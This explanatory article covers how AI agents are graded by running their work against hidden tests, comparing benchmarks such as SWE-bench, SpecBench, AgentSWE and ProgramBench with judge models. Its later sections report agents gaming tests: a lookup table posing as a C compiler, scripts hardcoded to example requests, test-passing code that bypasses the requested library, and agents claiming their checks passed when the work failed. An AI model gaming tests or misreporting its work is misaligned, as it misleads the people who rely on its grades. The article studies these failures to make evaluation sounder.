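# Grading AI agents by running their work against hidden tests

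## How is an agent graded by running its work?

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a shell or a web browser, to finish a task. Agents now write software, answer customers and operate desktop programs, and the people who build or buy them need to know how often the work is correct. One way to find out is to have a human expert or a judge model (a language model that rates or accepts another model's work) read the agent's plan or answer and decide whether it looks correct. The other way is to carry out the work on a computer and test the result. For example, if an agent is asked to repair a program, its grade depends on how the program behaves afterwards, regardless of what the agent wrote about the repair.

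A language model produces only text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the program that gives it tools, feeds back results and determines when it stops. Some scaffolds are elaborate, such as SWE-agent, which has a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks the code for errors, and its own search tool (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). To compare models on equal terms, the maintainers of the benchmark SWE-bench instead run every model in the same simple loop with only a command line. A grade therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

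The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that is usually a container or a virtual machine, and its finished work runs in one too. (A container is a sealed-off set of files and programs that behaves much like a small separate computer.) In software tasks, the agent submits a patch, which is a set of lines to add to and remove from a code base. A set of tests and scripts called the verifier then grades the finished run as a pass or a fail. The main part of the verifier is its hidden tests, which are automatic checks of the finished work that the agent cannot see while working. A software test is a short program that gives the software a known input and fails if the software does the wrong thing.

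### One task from start to verdict

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 2,294 such tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began when someone filed an issue, a written report of a bug or a request for a feature. A programmer then wrote a fix and tests for it, and the project's maintainers accepted both. The benchmark restores the project to its state before the fix, and a model has to resolve the issue.

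The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before a human programmer fixed it. On average, the issue is 195 words long and the code base has 438,000 lines, of which the programmer changed about 33, so much of the work is finding the right place to make the change. The agent does not see the programmer's patch, which serves as the reference solution (the known correct answer to the task), or the tests that came with it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) states, "The model does not see the tests." This applies only to the new tests and the list of tests that will count. The agent can read and run the project's older tests, which are part of the code base.

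The agent searches the files, tries things out, makes its edits and stops. What goes forward to grading is very little. According to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide*, a submission consists of the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch as a string of text. There is no field for an explanation. Jimenez and colleagues then grade the patch as follows:

1. Reset the code base to its state before the human fix, which wipes out any other changes.
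2. Start an environment with the right version of Python and the right supporting software, and install the project.
3. Add the new tests that came with the human fix.
4. Apply the agent's patch. If it does not fit the code, a script tries to repair its formatting and applies it again. If that fails too, the task scores zero.
5. Run the test files and record a pass or a fail for each test.

The current version of the grading program tests patches in containers, with a separate image for each task, according to SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference*. An image is the stored template from which a container starts, so every patch for a task runs under the same conditions.

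Two kinds of test decide the result. A fail-to-pass test checks that the bug is gone, so it fails before the work and should pass afterwards. A regression test (also called a pass-to-pass test in the SWE-bench literature) checks that the repair broke nothing else, so it passes before the work and must still pass afterwards. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests.

The rule is strict. A task counts as solved only if every fail-to-pass test and every regression test passes. Jimenez and colleagues treat a test that is missing from the log as a failed one, and they give no partial credit. An agent that removes the bug and breaks one older feature gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. The score for the whole benchmark is then

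score = solved tasks ÷ all tasks

so 400 solved tasks out of 500 make 80%. A patch that is empty or will not apply stays in the total as an unsolved task.

### A username that ends in a newline

The task with the identifier django__django-11099 is small enough to follow in full. Django is a framework for building websites, and it supplies more of SWE-bench's tasks than any other project. When someone picks a username, Django compares it with a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes which strings are allowed. The old pattern was

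`^[\w.@+-]+$`

`^` stands for the start of the string and `$` for the end. The part in square brackets allows letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks, and the `+` after it means "one or more of these". The pattern appears to allow nothing else.

Grosse told Django's developers in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that `$` has a little-known quirk. According to *Regular expression operations*, Python's official manual page, `$` matches at the very end of a string, but if the last character is a newline, it also matches just before that newline. A newline is the invisible character that ends a line of text, written `\n` in code. Django therefore accepted `"alice\n"` as a username, and a site could end up with two accounts that look identical on the screen. The quirk has surprised people who know Python well. In *r59896*, a note on a change to Python's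 documentation, amaury.forgeotdarc (2008) called the behaviour surprising and kept it because the language Perl does the same.

Python has stricter symbols for both ends of a string, `\A` for the very start and `\Z` for the very end. Grosse proposed using both, but the programmer who took on the ticket found that `\A` made no difference. `^` is looser than `\A` only in multi-line mode, which Django does not switch on here, so the old pattern already rejected a newline at the front. The final patch changes one line in each of Django's two username validators, replacing `$` with `\Z` and leaving `^` alone. Django still ships the pattern in that form.

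Suppose one agent follows only the first half of Grosse's advice and changes `^` to `\A`, while another follows only the second half and changes `$` to `\Z`. The first edit is in the right file, covers both validators, and replaces a looser symbol with a stricter one, so a reviewer in a hurry could well approve it as sensible hardening. The same reviewer might wonder why the second agent left the start of the pattern unchanged. Running the patterns shows which edit works.

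| Pattern | What a reader might say | `"alice"` | `"alice\n"` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `^[\w.@+-]+$` (old code) | "Only the listed characters get in." | accepted | accepted (the bug) |
| `\A[\w.@+-]+$` | "Stricter anchor, sensible hardening." | accepted | accepted (the bug) |
| `^[\w.@+-]+\Z` (reference solution) | "Tiny change. Why only one end?" | accepted | rejected |
| `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z` (Grosse's proposal) | "Thorough, both ends done." | accepted | rejected |

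A reader who knows the quirk would catch the bad patch. The test catches it by passing a string to the patched code and checking the result, which requires no knowledge of regular expressions.

Django's own tests work this way. The file *test_validators.py* has one test for each of the two validators. Each test goes through a list of names that the validator must accept, such as `"jean-marc"` or `"René"`, and a list that it must reject, such as `"o'connell"` and `"trailingnewline\n"`. Both tests fail on the newline with the old pattern and pass with `\Z`, which makes them fail-to-pass tests. The file also has tests of Django's password rules, which pass before and after the repair and so can serve as regression tests. The list of valid names is useful too, because an agent could remove the newline bug by rejecting every username, and the test would then fail on `"joe"`.

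This task is easy because the report itself contains a working fix, and some models can now reproduce the reference patch from memory. It illustrates how the grading works, but solving it is only weak evidence of how good a current agent is.

### Where the method comes from

Until about 2021, researchers mostly graded program-writing models by comparing the text of the model's program with a reference solution, often using BLEU, a measure of how much two texts overlap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) objected that many different programs do the same thing, and that no comparison of texts can allow for all of them. The Django patterns show the difficulty, since Grosse's correct proposal and the old, faulty pattern each differ from the reference solution by a single anchor. Chen and colleagues also found that the BLEU scores of their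 own model's right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. They instead proposed grading by tests, which they argued is how programmers judge each other's code anyway, and wrote 164 problems by hand for a test set called HumanEval. For each problem, they gave the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, then ran the model's code against an average of 7.7 tests. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each, while GPT-3, the general model it was based on, solved none.

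With 100 tries per problem, Codex produced at least one passing program for 70.2% of them, so a score means little unless one knows how many tries it allows. Chen and colleagues write pass@k for the chance that at least one of *k* tries passes. To estimate it for a problem they generate a larger number of programs, *n*, count the *c* that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* things out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that a random pick of *k* programs contains only failures. The benchmark's figure is the average over all problems. For someone who wants a bug fixed and has no hidden tests to pick the winner with, pass@1 is the figure that counts.

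HumanEval's problems are self-contained and often need only a few lines of code. SWE-bench applied the same idea to whole repositories, where the model has to find the fault before fixing it. In the first experiments, in 2023, the models did not yet work as agents. They received the issue and some files that a search program had picked, then wrote a patch in a single attempt. The best of them, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked, was 80.9%.

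Neither benchmark is still a good measure of leading models. HumanEval is far too easy for them, and OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tests and memorised solutions. The method is still used, however. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) criticises composite scores for not showing developers why they changed, but still calls end-to-end benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench the de facto way of evaluating model performance.

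### Work other than code

The method can grade any work that leaves an end state a program can inspect, not only patches. Terminal-Bench gives agents technical jobs at a command line, such as building the Linux kernel from source code or training a machine-learning model, and its tests check the end state.

In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent may finish by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that matters is whether the airline's database now contains a reservation. WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, checks shopping tasks by looking for the order in the shop's own records, because a confirmation page can appear without an order. OSWorld gives the agent a whole desktop computer, then runs scripts that inspect files, application settings, database contents and the state of windows and buttons.

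For many jobs, the end state covers only part of what people want. Anthropic outlines a test for an agent that handles a refund for an angry customer. A program can confirm that the ticket is closed, that the refund went through and that it did not exceed 100 dollars. A judge model then uses a written list of criteria to grade whether the agent showed any sympathy. A market survey or a scientific report may leave hardly any end state to inspect, so a person or a model still has to read it, and experts may disagree about whether it is complete.

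## Why run the work against hidden tests instead of judging how it looks?

Running an agent's work exposes failures that a reader misses, and hiding the tests makes it harder for the agent to fit its work to them. The first claim is more disputed, because judge models have become much better at reading code.

### One unmet precondition

A plan can be sensible at every step and still be impossible to carry out. Planning researchers study this with a toy problem called Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A natural plan is to take C off A, put A on B, and then put B on C. This plan reads well and takes the parts of the goal in order, but the hand can't carry out the last step because A is on top of B.

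A plan checker finds this fault mechanically. It keeps a list of the facts that hold at the moment, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, which are facts that the action adds to the list or removes from it. If the current list is *s*, the checker allows an action *a* only if all of its preconditions are in *s*, and then computes the new list

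s′ = (s − removed(a)) ∪ added(a)

It repeats this for each action and finally looks for the goal in the last list. Here is the natural plan under such a checker:

| Step | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lift C off A | hand empty, C on A, nothing on C | allowed |
| 2. Put C on the table | hand holds C | allowed |
| 3. Pick up A | hand empty, A on the table, nothing on A | allowed |
| 4. Put A on B | hand holds A, nothing on B | allowed |
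| 5. Pick up B | hand empty, B on the table, nothing on B | rejected: A is on B |

Such a checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a plan that would fail, as long as the actions are described correctly. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) compared a sound checker with a model's own criticism. GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 Blocksworld problems in a single attempt. It solved 55 when a second copy of GPT-4 criticised its plans and sent them back for revision, and 88 when a sound checker did this instead. The GPT-4 critic rarely rejected a good plan, but it approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were bad.

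Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati extended the comparison to other puzzles in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024). On several of these puzzles, GPT-4's results got worse when it criticized its own answers and improved when a sound checker judged them. Most of the improvement remained when the checker gave no explanation and GPT-4 just tried again, so the benefit came mainly from having wrong answers reliably rejected.

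These figures are out of date. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the same three researchers found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems without a critic. The experiments still show how a critic can fail when it has the same weakness as the planner, but they don't measure how often a current model would fail this way.

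A slip like the one in step 5 is more likely in a longer job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody repairs the errors, a 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step job only 37%. Anthropic makes the same point about agents, whose mistakes can compound because each action changes the environment for the next one. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so they succeed more often than this calculation predicts. But it still shows why a reader who finds nearly every step plausible has learned little about whether the whole job worked.

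Few real jobs come with a complete formal description of every action, so a plan checker is seldom available. A sandbox is the practical substitute. If a command needs a file that does not exist, it fails regardless of the plan. The substitute is weaker in one respect, because software tests try only some of the inputs the software may receive, whereas a plan checker determines whether a Blocksworld plan works.

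### How well judge models read code

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judge models with executed tests on the same patches. The patches came from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all made with the same minimal scaffold, and covered 250 issues. Three judge models, which could not run anything, each read the project's name, the issue and the patch, then decided whether the patch resolved the issue. On the 8,743 patches that all three judged, they were fairly good at recognising patches that passed the tests but poor at recognising those that failed. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the failed patches, and the other two judges accepted about 66%.

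The effect of such error rates on a score depends on how the errors combine. If an agent truly solves 60 of 100 tasks, a judge with GPT-6 Sol's median error rates would accept about 47 of the 60 good patches and 16 of the 40 bad ones, for a score of 63%. This is close to the true 60% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, and a quarter of the accepted patches do not work. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the same agent would score about 81%.

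On short, self-contained programs, judges do far better. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six current models from six vendors about a thousand Python and Java programs, each with its written requirement. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones.

| Study | Work judged | Judge | Bad work accepted | Good work rejected |
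|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | agents' patches to large projects | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| Li | same | GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| Li | same | GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |
| Farrag | short programs | average of six models | 1.0% | 3.7% |

Two differences probably explain most of the contrast. Farrag's reviewers saw the whole program, while Li's judges saw a few changed lines from a code base that may run to hundreds of thousands. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that missing context of this kind was the second most common reason for accepting wrong code. In 32% of the cases, the judge did not know that the task required a particular object or function. The bugs also came from different sources. Many of Farrag's buggy programs contain a deliberately planted defect, while the failed patches in Li's sample are agents' real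 attempts at a repair and have often passed whatever checks the agent ran before submitting them.

Li's results fit that second explanation. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the worse half. Li found the same association in eight configurations of a second scaffold, OpenHands, though this test used the same 250 issues. A capable agent's mistakes are apparently harder to spot. If the pattern holds for future agents, a judge that is good enough today will become too lenient as agents improve.

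Some earlier estimates made judges look worse than they were. Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had five older models review short programs and found that they often rejected correct code, especially when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. With that prompt, by Farrag's calculation, the models rejected an average of 60.7% of the programs labelled correct. The newer models Farrag tested rejected 20.3% under the same scoring. Farrag then found that the released test code for one of the three benchmarks defined its checks but never ran them, so some programs labelled correct were faulty. After the labels were corrected and unusable programs removed, the newer models' rate fell to 5.9%. Much of the overall drop came from better models, and the rest from correcting the data.

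### When the tests are the yardstick

Comparing judges with tests is circular if every disagreement counts as the judge's error. Some patches in Li's "failed" group may be correct repairs that the hidden tests wrongly reject, and some in the "passed" group may be wrong. Li treats the test results as a reference standard, not as the truth, and has not yet added an independent human review of the patches.

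This problem mostly disappears when the work does not run, since anyone would count a crash as a failure. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from a written requirement, for jobs such as translating scientific PDFs or analysing a database. In ten of the benchmark's tasks, the coding agent starts from an empty folder. The researchers ran the finished products on new cases. Of the runs for which they had a trace, 58% produced nothing to grade, nearly always because the product crashed or ran out of time.

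They also had a judge model read the source code of all 50 products without running it and score it on criteria that included how well the code covered the requirement. Excluding the products of the weakest coding agent, which did worst on both measures, those that scored zero when executed averaged 44.2 out of 100 from the judge, and those that scored above zero averaged 45.8. This is good evidence that code can look complete but do nothing when run, although it comes from one judge with broad criteria, and a judge asked only whether the code would run might have done better.

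Asking human experts is another way to avoid the circularity. For AgentRewardBench, experts marked recorded runs by web agents as successes or failures. According to Li, AgentRewardBench found that judge models overestimated the agents' success, while the benchmarks' own rule-based checks underestimated it. So an automatic check can also be wrong, by rejecting good work that takes an unexpected form.

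Solid evidence shows that running the work catches failures that reading it misses, at least for patches and larger programs. The claim that hidden-test scores predict an agent's performance in actual use better than a judge's scores do rests mostly on argument so far. None of these studies measured how the agents performed in actual use, and METR (2026) found that project maintainers would not merge many of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests.

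A judge may be good enough for ranking agents. Li's three judges ordered roughly seven in eight pairs of agents the same way the tests did. They were less reliable on close comparisons, which developers face when deciding whether to release a new version. One change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its test score by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The judges GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol scored the new version 8.0 and 9.6 points higher than the old one.

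### Shared blind spots and persuasion

A judge model is trained on much the same text as the model it grades, so it may accept the same wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* provides some support for this. Its judges systematically underrated the correctness of human-written code and graded model-written code more leniently. The study suggests that human code looks less natural to a model.

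The evidence that a model favours its own family is weak. Li found that in the web-agent runs, a Claude judge accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. But a Llama judge accepted Llama's failures 7.9 points less often, and most of the other comparisons showed no clear effect.

A judge that doesn't run the code can also miss small logical errors that one well-chosen input would reveal. *DevBench* (2026), a code completion benchmark, analyzes 50 cases in which its judge disagreed with human annotators. The judge's score was too high in 31 of them. In 19 of those, the code was well formed and suited its surroundings but contained a small logical error, such as a loop that stops one item too early or a reference to the wrong variable.

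The argument about persuasion is that once somebody uses the judge's verdicts to train or select agents, whatever raises the verdicts spreads, whether or not it improves the work. Li cites two earlier results of this kind. Gao and colleagues (2023) trained models against a fixed model of human preferences and found that true quality eventually fell while the measured reward kept rising. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make human evaluators more likely to accept the trained model's wrong answers.

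Li had judges assess the same patches with and without the agent's own closing message. The message did not make the judges detectably more likely to accept failed patches, so judges do not necessarily fall for any confident claim. But nobody had trained those agents to please those judges, so the result does not count against the argument about training.

### What judges do better

One reason to use judge models is that much work has no test. Even when a test is possible, somebody has to write it, and a model that can recognise correct code may still write bad tests for it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared the two skills on 2,464 solutions to short programming problems, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. As judges, the models scored 0.74 to 0.90 on F1, a combined measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The test suites they wrote caught at least 94% of the wrong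 solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. For a team without good tests, asking a model for a verdict can be safer than asking it for a test suite.

If a reference solution is known to be correct, a benchmark author can run it against each test suite beforehand and discard the suites that reject it. Among the suites that accepted the reference solution, fewer than 5% of correct solutions failed. However, a user with a new problem usually has no reference solution to run.

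Judges can also give reasons. A failed test may show only that the output was wrong, whereas a reviewer can point to the faulty line and propose a repair. When Farrag's reviewers had to explain their verdicts and correctly rejected a program, their proposed fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of those reviews. Requiring explanations also slightly raised the share of correct programs they rejected, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

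Test results don't capture everything people want from a patch. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge model accepted 93% of the patches that human raters had agreed were valid. It also accepted 22 patches that the raters rejected, but the raters had at first disagreed about 14 of those. A common dispute was whether a patch may change more than the issue asks for, which is a policy question that no test of the program's behaviour can settle.

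*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a repair agent in daily use at a company. The agent already had feedback from running tests, and a judge was added to filter out patches that engineers would dislike before they saw them. On a benchmark of engineers' preferences, the judge correctly flagged 72 unacceptable patches and wrongly flagged 11 acceptable ones. Judges may even be better than held-out tests at detecting agents that game their tests, as they were in EvilGenie, an earlier benchmark cited in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026).

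Finally, a judge can be given test results as well as the text. Farrag describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which six model reviewers received the official test results for patches instead of unchecked evidence. Five of the six then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. In another study that Farrag cites, telling two judges that all tests had passed made no significant difference to their verdicts. The benefit seems to depend on what information the judge receives and whether the judge uses it. These results favour running the code, but they don't settle who should interpret the outcome.

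### Why the agent should not see the tests

Running an agent's work removes the reward for a persuasive explanation, but it creates a reward for passing the tests by any means. If the agent can read the tests or run them without limit, passing them is much easier than meeting the full requirement. Programmers normally give agents some tests to work with, so it matters in practice how well success on those tests predicts success on tests the agent hasn't seen.

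Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure this. It has 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification states that such combinations will occur, and a reference program passes both sets, so the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification.

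Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Their scores on the hidden tests were often much lower, and the gap widened with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines. However, program size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the trend that Zhao and colleagues fitted.

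The most extreme case came from the coding agent Codex, which had to write a compiler for C, a program that translates C code into instructions the machine can execute. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program around the agent discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

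Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but that name is too broad. By their count, deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the agent had written each feature as a separate piece that could not work with the others. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An honest programmer who ran out of time could leave the same gap. The cause matters less to someone choosing an agent, because the visible score would have been badly misleading in either case.

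Showing the agent better tests does not reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. More visible tests help an agent that can do the work and lacks only the feedback.

AgentSWE hides its cases in a similar way. Wang and colleagues give the coding agent a requirement and two worked examples. In tasks that start from an empty folder, the agent may submit up to ten versions of its product within eight hours, and after each one it receives a score and feedback on the two examples. Wang and colleagues then freeze the product and run it on six cases the agent has never seen. A product that crashes or delivers nothing readable scores zero. Otherwise, a judge model grades the product's output, so the method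 combines execution with judging.

Eleven of the 50 products scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of them was a 2,073-line script that recognised phrases from the two example requests and ran database queries written specially for them. It scored 96 on the examples and crashed on all six unseen cases.

Part of that drop is by design, because the unseen cases cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. AgentSWE's five optimisation tasks give a fairer measure of overfitting, because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agent improves an existing agent, and the average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. Even this gap includes some luck, since Wang and colleagues kept whichever version did best on the visible cases, which favours versions that happened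 to score well on them.

Still, it makes sense to give an agent some examples and grade it on others. When Wang and colleagues withheld the examples on two of the tasks, the products scored 0 and 4.2 on unseen cases. With two examples, they scored 34.3 and 33.5. With four, one score stayed about the same and the other fell to 15.2, though that fall may be chance because there were only three products per condition.

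Hiding the tests' code is not enough if the agent can keep asking for the results. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, a package of code that other programs can call. A suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser, through a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. The agent had no access to the tests in six runs, while in twelve others it could run them at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

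Without access, the agents passed between 148 and 189 tests and delivered an incomplete but genuine library. With access, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of the twelve, the agent had written behaviour straight into the demonstration page, leaving at least one of four main functions that Ma and colleagues checked either missing from the library or unused. One run had no library. Ma and colleagues confirmed the problem by disabling parts of the library. When they switched off the library's code for resizing columns in one product with a perfect score, all 29 resizing tests still passed.

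The agents had not broken any rule of the test suite, and the table on the page did work. But they treated the work as finished once every test passed, although the instructions asked for reusable parts and half of the runs with access to the tests included a warning that the tests were an aid and not the goal. SWE-bench prevents agents from using hidden test results to decide when to stop by running the tests only after the agent has stopped. That would not have been enough here, because a product with an unused library passes these 222 tests no matter when they run. Ma and colleagues found the unused code only by inspecting the source of each product.

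## How are tasks and hidden tests built and checked?

A grade is only as good as the hidden tests behind it. Ideally, the tests accept all correct work and reject everything else. Turing, a company that contributed tasks to the latest version of Terminal-Bench, reports that validating a task costs more than building it.

### The task package

Benchmark authors usually store each task as a small folder. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a Terminal-Bench folder has four main parts: an instruction in ordinary language, an environment (the files and the recipe for the agent's container), a reference solution and a verifier. SWE-bench tasks have the same parts, with the issue as the instruction and the old code base as the environment.

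Task authors include a reference solution, which grading does not require, to prove that the task is possible and that the tests accept at least one way of doing it.

### Where the tests come from

Reusing existing tests takes the least work. SWE-bench uses the tests that came with each human fix, so it didn't need new ones. People who knew the software wrote these tests, but they did so to keep one particular fix working, not to grade other people's solutions. The tests may therefore check too little or require details that the issue never mentions.

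Mining tests this way also requires a project with suitable tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) found no tests in 59 of the 200 open-source projects it examined. In the others, most or all of the tests checked individual functions inside the code. These tests call functions by name, so they can't grade a program that an agent has organised in its own way.

The alternative is to write tests specifically for grading agents. Students and industry researchers wrote Terminal-Bench's launch tasks by hand. An author who writes the instruction, the solution and the tests together can make the tests cover exactly what the instruction asks for. Terminal-Bench's call for new tasks requires that a solution pass "if and only if it correctly completes the task", and its maintainers approve each idea before the contributor builds it. The drawback is that each task takes a lot of work,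 and version 2.0 of the benchmark had only 89 tasks.

A model can also write the tests, provided it has a reliable source of right answers. In ProgramBench, that source is a working program. The agent under test receives a compiled program, which it can run but not read, along with the program's documentation. It must then write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to FFmpeg, which processes video and sound. Yang and colleagues built each task as follows, using an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of the work:

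1. Choose an open-source project that produces a standalone program, and have the agent compile it. This program is the reference.
2. Have the agent study the program, its source code, its documentation and any existing tests, then write tests of the program's visible behaviour, such as what it prints and which files it creates. Existing tests of this kind go into the suite too.
3. Measure line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests, and have the agent write more tests for the lines that did not run.
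4. Run the tests on the reference program and check them with a linter, a script that searches code for known bad patterns. The agent revises every test that the reference fails or the linter flags, and continues until coverage reaches a target.
5. Discard any remaining test that the reference program does not pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes.
6. Seal the environment by copying the program and its documentation into a fresh container, without the source code, the version history or leftovers from compiling.

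The linter is meant to catch tests that run a program but check almost nothing. One generated test started a program with the option `--help` and checked only that it exited without an error. Another looked for an asterisk somewhere in the output. When the agent wrote tests without the linter and the trial runs, a dummy program passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests. With both, it passed 3.7%, and the final filter removed the tests it still passed. Four leading models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking did not change.

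Measuring coverage increased the size of the test suites even more. A single request for a comprehensive suite produced an average of 28 tests per task, whereas the loop with coverage measurement produced a median of 750. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests ran an average of 79.7% of the program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the generated tests. On 12 projects whose developers maintain tests of the whole program, they covered slightly less than the developers' tests, 62% against 66%. Coverage also measures only whether a line ran, not whether any test checked what it did.

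Generated tests may demand too much as well as too little. Yang and colleagues argue that their tests contain no hidden requirements, because the agent can run the reference program on any input and see the expected output. They found no test that used an undocumented option. In five tasks, the output could plausibly have depended on details such as rounding, but they found no test that checked them. Access to the reference program is a good answer to the worry that a requirement is impossible to discover. But the program's output counts as correct even when the program has a bug, so an agent that fixes the bug can fail the task.

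A solution must pass every test, and the median task has 770. None of the nine models in the original experiments solved a task, and Mercor's *ProgramBench* leaderboard, which covers 100 tasks, lists a top score of 4.3%. Most of the difficulty is probably real, but no independent rebuild had passed a whole suite when the benchmark came out, so nobody could confirm that a fully correct rebuild would pass. Vetto, which has a rival set of 50 tasks called *ProgramBench Vetted*, audited the released tasks and reported problems with duplicate tests, faulty environments, exploitable grading and fairness. Duplicfate tests matter most for partial scores, because an agent earns credit several times for one behaviour.

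### Testing an end state

Tasks other than coding need a different kind of answer key. In tau-bench, an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop, and the verifier compares the final database with the one that correct handling would have produced. For some requests, the verifier also checks the agent's reply for particular text.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for comparing the end state of an agent's work with an expected result. The expected result must include every acceptable end state, the comparison must cover things the agent should have left alone, and the expected state must be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by accident.

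tau-bench meets the condition about things left alone, because it compares the whole database. If an agent changes the right booking and also cancels a stranger's flight, it fails. OSWorld's scripts inspect only the files and settings that matter for the task. An agent could therefore rename the right file, delete the one next to it and still pass.

A verifier can also pass an agent that has only produced a sign of success. In CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites, one type of attack uses the command SLEEP to make a database pause, and the agent learns about the database's contents from the delay. The verifier searched the database's log for SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this overestimated performance by 32.5%.

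Programs can now check quite varied kinds of work. Terminal-Bench 3.0, whose first release has 74 tasks, accepts mechanical designs, music scores, formal proofs and business decisions as well as code. Its verifier runs in a separate container from the agent and receives only the finished files.

Sometimes the right end state exists only while another program is running. *GameSWE* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on mods, which are add-ons that players write for video games. The benchmark has 150 tasks for 12 games, including Minecraft and Stardew Valley. The agent repairs a faulty mod in 100 of the tasks and builds a requested feature in the other 50. The test program compiles the submission, loads it into the real game with any other mods it depends on, runs the tests, and checks that the game shuts down cleanly.

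Each test sets up a situation, performs actions in the game and checks the result. For example, a mod for the game Garry's Mod had to save a player's equipment. Its tests kill and revive the player, restart the server, and check that the player keeps the equipment throughout. Shen and colleagues wrote the tests by hand, with a median of 11 fail-to-pass and 4 regression tests per task.

The best agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, solved 69.0% of the tasks, averaged over the games. In 427 of the 617 failed attempts across all seven models, the agent's code loaded into the game but failed there. In one failure, the code added new cards to the card game Balatro only if a certain component was a function. In the game, that component is a table that other code can call like a function, so the cards never appeared.

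In at least 191 of the failed attempts, the agent reported that its own checks had passed. The agents had no access to the games, so they had to base those checks on their own assumptions about how a game behaves. Shen and colleagues conclude that no check outside the running game would have revealed the 427 failures. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they did not test the same submissions in a careful imitation of the game.

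### Checks before release

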